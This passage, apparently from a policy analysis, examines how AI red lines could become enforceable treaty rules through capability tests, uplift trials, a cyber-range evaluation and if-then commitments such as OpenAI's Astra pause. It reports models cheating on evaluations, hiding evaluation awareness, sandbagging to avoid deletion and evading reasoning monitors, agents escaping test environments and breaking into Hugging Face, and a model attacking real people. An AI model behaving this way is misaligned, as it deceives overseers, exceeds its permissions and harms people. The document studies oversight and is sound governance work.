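A rule using both measurements might read: "No developer may start reinforcement learning on a model whose loss on the inspectorate's secret text is below the agreed figure, or run a finished model that scores above the agreed figure on the capability index outside a registered test facility, without the inspectorate's permission." An inspector could record both scores, the date reinforcement learning started and whether the inspectorate had given permission. Updating the index, deciding when to grant permission and deciding whether a developer had deliberately raised its model's loss would take judgment. To deal with deliberately raised loss, the drafters could borrow "capable of" from the missile regime and count the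 lowest loss a model reaches after a short period of further training on ordinary text. A model whose loss was high only because of an odd format or a missing letter should improve quickly, much as a rocket flies farther with full tanks.

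## Testing for the capability itself

A general performance score is a poor measure of any particular danger, so a drafter may prefer to name the danger in the rule. The Beijing red line on weapons already does this by forbidding systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. An inspector would have to enforce it with capability evaluations.

Two competent testers could design such an evaluation quite differently, so the rule still depends on judgment. States can settle many of the design choices in advance, and an inspector can then record the score as a fact. But the rule then forbids a certain result on a certain test, which is another proxy for the danger.

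### From a threat to a score

Testers start with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. For the weapons red line, the actor could be a lone amateur, a terrorist group with one trained biologist, or a government program. The Beijing signatories did not specify which. An amateur may need help with laboratory skills that a government scientist already has, so a test designed for one can miss what matters to the other.

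The testers then turn the threat into a task. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, and experts have to judge how similar it is. In cybersecurity, the task can be closer to a real attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved from "capture the flag" puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with several operating systems and defensive software. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for the risks AISI wanted to study.

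Next, the testers choose their subjects. In an uplift trial, some people get the AI and the rest use the tools they already had. The testers must judge whether their recruits resemble the people in the threat model, who may be more determined than paid volunteers. In an automated test, the model works alone, and the testers choose the tools, instructions and software around it.

Testers must also try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They may switch off its refusals, allow repeated attempts or teach the volunteers how to question it. This work has no natural stopping point. AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing changes its measured capability, and even how fast the leading models seem to be improving. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers had a small budget.

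Scoring requires judgment because models cheat. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and it treats its counts as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some cases. In one evaluation, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's own systems by running code on an outside service. Testers have to decide whether an unexpected route to the answer is cheating or the skill they want to measure, which is hard in hacking evaluations.

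The last step, from the score to the real danger, takes the most judgment. You can't tell from a score how many people would attempt an attack, how well defenses would hold or how many victims there would be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list what researchers still don't know about this step. Nuclear engineers can name most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on what that is.

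### How much is "substantially"?

Even if everyone accepts a trial's results, they may disagree about whether the uplift is substantial. If *p*₀ is the share of people who succeed with their existing tools and *p*₁ is the share who succeed with the AI, uplift can be a ratio or a difference:

ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀  and  difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Suppose testers try the same model on three groups, with these invented results:

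| Group | Succeed with existing tools | Succeed with the AI | Ratio | Difference | If the limit is a ratio of 2 | If the limit is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 percent | 4 percent | 4 | 3 points | Banned | Allowed |
| Biology graduates | 10 percent | 22 percent | 2.2 | 12 points | Banned | Banned |
| Virus specialists | 60 percent | 75 percent | 1.25 | 15 points | Allowed | Banned |

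A developer who wanted to pass would ask for specialists under the first limit and novices under the second. Neither limit accounts for how many people are in each group. If 10,000 novices and 100 specialists attempted the task, the AI would add 300 successes among novices and 15 among specialists.

Uplift varies with expertise, and contrary to what people expect, experts sometimes gain more than novices. In a trial of 50 biology experts and 50 students that OpenAI published in January 2024, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither result was statistically significant.

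The result also depends on which earlier tools the new model is compared with. Suppose 10 percent of the graduates succeed with a search engine, 18 percent with last year's AI model and 22 percent with the new one. The new model more than doubles their success rate compared with the search engine, but raises it by only about a fifth compared with the older model. The second comparison seems fairer to a developer whose rivals' models are already on sale. But if every new model raised the success rate by a fifth over the last, ten releases would raise it sixfold without any of them reaching a ratio of 2. Negotiators could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a certain date, but as better open-weight models became available, new models would increasingly be held responsible for abilities that people could already get from models anyone can download.

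### What trials with people have found

The main uplift trials of 2025 and 2026 give very different answers, largely because some tested planning and others tested laboratory work.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, each with a margin of 13 points, for a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and 5 or more a significant added risk, and it tightened the model's safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. But with the control group at 25 percent, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached the threshold of 5.

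AISI reported in December 2025 that novices with AI models were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio found a similar effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Their novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

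The largest laboratory trial found much less. Active Site, a nonprofit research group, describes it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from genetic material. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

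This fits the other trials if the main obstacle is now a lack of practical skill rather than a lack of written advice. The Beijing line forbids helping people "design" weapons, so the planning trials are more relevant to it than the laboratory trial. If the verb were changed to "produce", the laboratory trial would be the relevant one, and the same generation of models might comply with the line.

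The laboratory trial was also too small to settle much. About four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence, compared with about five of the 76 with only the internet. By a standard calculation, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times that rate. With this much uncertainty, whether a model passes depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule that puts the burden on developers might read: "No developer may release a model until a registered trial has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that novices using it complete the agreed laboratory task less than twice as often as novices using only the internet." The mid-2025 models would have failed, even though the people using them completed the sequence slightly less often. They would have passed a rule that banned only models that a trial had shown to double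 the completion rate.

An inspector could record how many people took part, how many completed the task under the agreed criteria, and whether the result met the confidence requirement. It would take judgment to decide whether the task is a good stand-in for making a weapon, whether the volunteers were the right kind of novice, and whether they had learned to use the model well enough.

Passing would also require a large, slow trial. If 5 percent of novices succeed without AI and the model makes no difference, a developer would need about 620 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of passing. In total, that is eight times as many people as Active Site recruited, and its trial took a whole summer. By the time Active Site published the results, in February 2026, developers had released stronger models.

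### The December 2026 cyber range test

Hacking tests don't need human volunteers, so testers can run them faster and more often. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has no planted way in, unlike an earlier one.

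The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. They had to take control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled version of the administrator's password. AISI gave them this goal and no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the outcome:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
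|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. To succeed, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Only in April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a weakly defended 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

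*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A built-in Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

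A treaty body should weigh these caveats differently. The disabled safeguards would matter under a rule about what the public can do with a model, but the Beijing line on cyberattacks covers what a system is "able to" do, and someone who stole the weights could disable the safeguards too. The absence of defenders matters more because a security team might have noticed an intruder that stayed for 15 hours, though many smaller organizations have nobody watching around the clock. The router mistake is the most serious because it removed part of the task. It is also the easiest to correct, since another 12 runs on a repaired network would cost only about $2,000 in model use.

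Some of the conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz notes that AISI expects better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Zorz also notes that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate below 78 percent on this network would do that less than one time in 20. But every run was on the same network, and more runs there would not show how the model does elsewhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. A treaty that banned any model able to solve Zero Energy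 would have banned GPT-6 Astra, but one based on the Elite challenges would have allowed it.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. A test on one simulated network can't establish the first ability, but it is good evidence of the second. The evidence is weaker for the Beijing line, because that line requires attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and the models stopped after recovering a password.

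A reasonable treaty body would therefore find that both models can take over a well-built network without human help once they can reach its internal services. It would order a rerun with the router repaired and defenders at work before finding that either model had crossed the line. Until then, who bears the burden of proof would matter. IDAIS placed it on developers, and OpenAI could hardly use these results to demonstrate that its models will not cross the line. If inspectors instead had to prove a violation, OpenAI could cite every caveat on AISI's list in its defense.

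Public warnings need less proof than legal findings. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC used the same results to urge organizations to reassess their risks.

### The case for testing

Tests examine the finished model, so they can reveal abilities that its developer never intended and that no record of its training would show. Testers can also run the same test on every model. Zero Energy clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, from its successors, which succeeded in every completed run.

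Tests can also be quick enough to use before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, several days before OpenAI launched it. Automated tests are also repeatable, so a government that doubts a result can set up the same network and run the test again. Governments have begun to cooperate on testing. British and American officials jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and AISI reports that the model trailed the leading closed American models. An international network of government testers met in Seoul in July 2026 to agree on good practice. These governments are mostly friendly with one another, but rivals could use the same methods.

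States can remove most of the remaining discretion by agreeing on the test network, the budget, the number of runs and the pass mark before anyone tests a model. They would also have to keep the network secret from developers.

As models improve, a test can stop distinguishing between the strongest ones, but this is a smaller problem for a ban than for a ranking. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated network called Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last "a lot longer". Zero Energy can no longer show which of two Astra models is the better hacker, but it can still identify models that can break into such a network. It would become a poor basis for a ban only if real networks became much better defended than the simulated one, since the ban would then cover models that could do little damage.

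### When a model suspects a test

All this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. It may not if it can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model chooses to behave.

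Models don't always reveal such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites an earlier AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters much less for tests of skill. If it suspects a test and still breaks into a network, it has shown that it can, provided it did not cheat. The danger is that it will deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. In an AISI exercise that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, further training on a single correct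 example consistently restored the models' full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A dangerous model has an incentive to behave well in a test for deception or power-seeking. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in 96 percent of tests, the testers will see it misbehave in only 0.2 percent of them and will underestimate the 5 percent rate by a factor of 25.

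Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 is such a model, since it could consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often the model is aware of being tested but barely estimating how this changes its behavior. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, and 43 percent of transcripts received one, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. An inspector who relied on such scores would still depend on judgment, because two competent judges could easily differ over whether a transcript deserves a 5 or a 6.

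Small experiments suggest that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line in the instructions saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 percent to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing models' awareness of a test made covert harmful behavior more common.

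Even well-informed testers can disagree about why a model behaves well. After AI agents acted against real people during an AISI test in July 2026, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, the most aggressive model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

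Bad behavior in a test remains informative even if a developer argues that its model attacked only because it believed its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

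Testers could try to make tests indistinguishable from real use, but realistic tests can be dangerous, as AISI learned when it gave agents internet access. They could also look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, partly to detect awareness of being tested that never appears in the written reasoning. A company would have to let foreign inspectors examine its most valuable secret, and the inspectors would still have to interpret what they found.

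A treaty could treat a failed test as evidence that a model violated the line on power-seeking, which forbids a behavior, but should give little weight to a pass. The line on deception forbids an ability, so testers could partly check it by instructing a model to mislead them about its hacking ability and seeing whether it succeeds. A success would show that the model has the forbidden ability to deceive, even if it has never used it without instructions. A failure could mean that the model is bad at deception or that it is good enough to hide that ability.

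## Writing the red line as an if-then commitment

A capability test changes nothing unless a rule attaches a consequence to the result. Under a flat ban, a developer whose model fails the test has broken the law by building it, perhaps unintentionally. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified protective step if a specified capability appears, and usually to stop deploying or developing the model if the protection isn't ready. A developer can make this promise without predicting when the capability will appear, just as a ski resort can promise to close a slope after heavy snow until its crew has set off controlled avalanches.

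### Karnofsky's tripwire

Holden Karnofsky, who helped the testing organization METR develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent.

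If a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

This is far more specific than the Beijing line on weapons because it describes the user and quantifies success. But testers still have to use easier stand-in tasks, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting the duty when results show a model getting close to the tripwire. To choose these tasks, researchers could have a human expert play the AI and advise volunteers by chat. The transcripts would show which steps people need the most help with, and testers could then ask a model the same questions.

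### From Seoul to company policies

Sixteen companies adopted the general form of an if-then commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" without adequate protection. In the extreme, they promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They also agreed to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) examines that promise in detail.

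The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their governments "as appropriate". Sixteen companies could therefore keep the same promise with sixteen different red lines. The three best-known policies already differed in what they required:

| Policy | Upper levels | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | AI Safety Level 3, for models that substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, with higher levels to follow | Stronger security and misuse protection, and a pause if these were not ready |
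| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose severe risks | A pause or "additional protocols", with protections chosen case by case |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical, for capabilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent | A halt to development until it had specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In biology, for example, a model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new germ that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects.

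The promise to halt uses the word "specified," so read literally, it lets OpenAI resume once it has written down an adequate standard. Another part of the framework, however, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. A treaty would have to state whether the developer must describe the protection, install it, or show that it works.

The framework also covers only part of the Beijing list. It sets triggers for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-improvement. Undermining safeguards, which includes deception, is a "research category", as is a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI has not set a level of either that would require it to halt development.

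### How the companies changed their promises

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical after taking safeguards into account. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The April 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels, which also removed the medium limit on release. Fortune (2025) reported that the change split safety experts. Supporters welcomed clearer risk categories and more attention to models that replicate or evade safeguards.

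OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. That definition requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive", since the first version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the Critical threshold for hacking "sounds extremely high" and that nobody can tell how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

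The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's 2023 policy went further, requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On February 24, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a version that lacks this commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic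 narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The version in effect since July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review of those reports.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders considered this a broken promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew bind him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever it chose.

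Anthropic's reason for the change is a good argument for a treaty. A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, but it loses much less if its rivals have to stop at the same point.

### What OpenAI paused for Astra

In August 2026, a model called Astra came close enough to OpenAI's highest level to test the promise to halt. These events overlapped with OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face, but Astra was not involved in the break-in.

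| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Described its new safeguards and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
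| August 28 | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that fell short of its new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Activities that met the controls could continue. OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra the longest, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

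It is hard to tell how much of the delay the if-then commitment caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident in one post and to both developments in another. The large run had already been going again for four days when OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, so the confirmation did not lead to a new pause. A treaty inspector would need a list of the suspended jobs, with the reason for each suspension and when it started and ended.

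OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company introduced, which examines models' internal activity, reasoning and actions and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. An inspector could check the alert times in the logs, but would need experts to judge how much the monitors miss.

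In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September 1 post still used the 2025 definition of Critical.

### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI thinks the model's prior knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it remembered. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, where it also used two previously unknown flaws.

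OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They provided source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Asked to adapt the attack to the official version, it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

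The outside evidence was more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of the two Critical triggers for hacking requires a model to develop attacks on many hardened systems, so a company could have cited Irregular's finding to avoid the rating. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which the UK's cyber range results later supported. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*).

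The strict reading restricted OpenAI less than it would have under a ban, since OpenAI could still release the model once it found the safeguards sufficient. This is an advantage of the if-then form, because developers have less reason to deny a capability when admitting it does not end the project. It also shifts much of the pressure to the decision about whether the safeguards are good enough.

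### Who judged the safeguards

The company answered that question itself, through its Safety Advisory Group and leadership. Under the framework, leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outside testers contributed evidence, but the framework gives them no power to block a release.

OpenAI published some of the results. Without the company's other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56 percent of the time to break into a decoy system instead of solving its assigned task, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but *Path to Astra* does not state what score the company would have considered too low.

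OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over its written reasoning. When AISI told models to follow certain constraints in their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 percent. AISI did not have time to complete its monitoring tests on Astra as an agent and drew no conclusion about whether monitors would catch it. OpenAI's own tests were somewhat reassuring, as monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on the decoy.

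OpenAI also restricted what customers could do with the model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that only a group of testers got the advanced hacking functions at first. OpenAI had a commercial reason to widen that access because, according to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue.

Constantin's main criticism concerned containment. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August 7 announcement, once reaching Hugging Face. A promise to develop a dangerous model only under secure conditions offers little protection if the developer overestimates how secure those conditions are. OpenAI had lowered some safeguards for those tests. It says its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it bases this on its own later testing.

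### A treaty version

A treaty would have to settle matters that OpenAI could decide as it went along. The last column gives one possible set of terms for a rule on hacking.

| Element | In the Astra case | In a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | One company | The United States, China and any other state with a leading developer, each binding its own companies |
| Trigger | A description that the company interpreted | One successful takeover of an agreed test network in 30 runs, with a missed test counting as a success |
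| Tester | Company staff, with help from outside firms | An accredited team that the developer neither chooses nor pays |
| Protective step | Controls that the company designed during the pause | Controls listed in advance, including encrypted weights, isolated networks and live monitoring |
| Deadline | Set by the company | 72 hours to stop work that lacks the controls, and a new test every 30 days during training |
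| Revision | By the company, with a rewrite under way during the case | A yearly review, with no loosening while a case is open |

An illustrative rule could read: "If a model takes over the agreed test network in any of 30 official runs, its developer must within 72 hours stop all training and use of the model outside registered test facilities until the inspectorate certifies that the listed safeguards work." An inspector could record the test results, when the developer stopped, and whether it had installed each safeguard. Certifying that the safeguards work would take judgment, as would choosing a network that resembles the ones states want to protect.

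The treaty's duty should take effect before a final rating. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed finding, and a rule triggered by confirmation would have left the model without extra protection during that time. Counting a missed test as a success similarly prevents a developer from delaying the duty by delaying the test.

States would also want to know what happens if a rival cheats. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for cases where a developer outside the system is close to building a more capable model. If each state could invoke such a clause based on its own intelligence alone, a single unconfirmed report might be enough to collapse the treaty. The drafter could require a finding by the inspectorate before any state invokes the clause, and could borrow OpenAI's condition that a party relaxing its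 safeguards must still be more protective than the violator.

### Why states might sign

An if-then rule puts little burden on developers until a model gets close to the trigger. They have to pay for tests, but they can train and sell harmless models of any size, which a compute cap would not allow. Once a model reaches the trigger, the burden is substantial, as OpenAI's monitoring bill and delayed research show, but by then there is evidence of a danger to weigh against it.

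Governments can also sign without agreeing on forecasts. A government that expects AI to design new pathogens within a year gets protection in time, and one that thinks this will never happen can sign expecting the duty never to apply. Karnofsky adds that a published trigger helps companies plan, since they know what protection they will need and can start building it early.

An if-then commitment is most attractive while nobody has the capability or knows who will get it first. Astra already has advanced hacking abilities, so a treaty triggered by those abilities would burden an American company from the first day, and the US government would know this during the negotiations. If-then commitments are better suited to dangers still ahead, such as biological weapons, where OpenAI found that Astra had not reached Critical, and self-improvement, where it had not reached even High.

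### The incentive not to find the capability

A developer that fails to find a dangerous ability can keep working as before, so it has a reason not to test thoroughly. Suppose a model takes over the test network in 10 percent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 41 percent for 5 runs, 72 percent for 12 and 96 percent for 30. A developer that could choose the number of runs could stop at 5 and have a 59 percent chance of avoiding the trigger without falsifying anything.

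Developers also currently set the thresholds themselves. For Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three earlier tests for Critical biological ability and added three new ones. It based the new thresholds on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting them was "difficult". Astra fell below all of the new thresholds. Nothing suggests that OpenAI adjusted them to get that result, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept them on trust.

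The model might also hide the ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If testers cannot overcome deliberate underperformance, a treaty could adopt the *Preparedness Framework*'s remedy of assuming the highest score the model might plausibly have reached, though someone would have to estimate that score.

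### Disputes over the trigger

Some proposals do not specify the trigger. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, from November 2024, would have states stop dangerous training when AI comes too close to escaping human control, and would let the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States, China and other countries decide when that is. A reader called harfe objected that this leaves the crucial details for others to settle later. States might sign such a treaty more readily, but they would then have to agree on the trigger when one of them was about to lose from it.

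Setting the trigger early does not ensure that anyone will respect it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have considered obvious reasons to pause, such as apparent deception. Each step looks small by the time it arrives, and people get used to it. This is a reason to make a trigger harder to loosen than to tighten, though a rule written in 2020 might have stopped models that turned out to be fairly safe.

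### A late start

By design, the main duty begins when the dangerous ability exists or is close. A warning level below the trigger helps only if models approach the trigger gradually, and they may not. On Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's test of breaking out of software restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets and Astra on 10. If a treaty had set the warning level at 5 targets and the trigger at 8, tests of these two finished models would have given no warning before Astra passed the trigger. Regular tests during training could catch such a jump, but the developer would still need to have the protection ready beforehand.

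Some triggers are met late because of how they are defined. One of OpenAI's two Critical triggers for self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. By the time a company could confirm this, it might have trained several more generations. OpenAI's other trigger, an AI research scientist better than any human, could be met earlier but is harder to measure.

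*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* argues for the conditional treaty. One reader asked in response whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". That depends on what the developer must do before the trigger is reached. Karnofsky's version requires safe storage as soon as a model has the tripwire ability, so the developer has to build secure facilities in advance. A treaty could make that requirement explicit by barring any developer from starting a large training run until inspectors have checked the facilities it would need if the trigger were reached.

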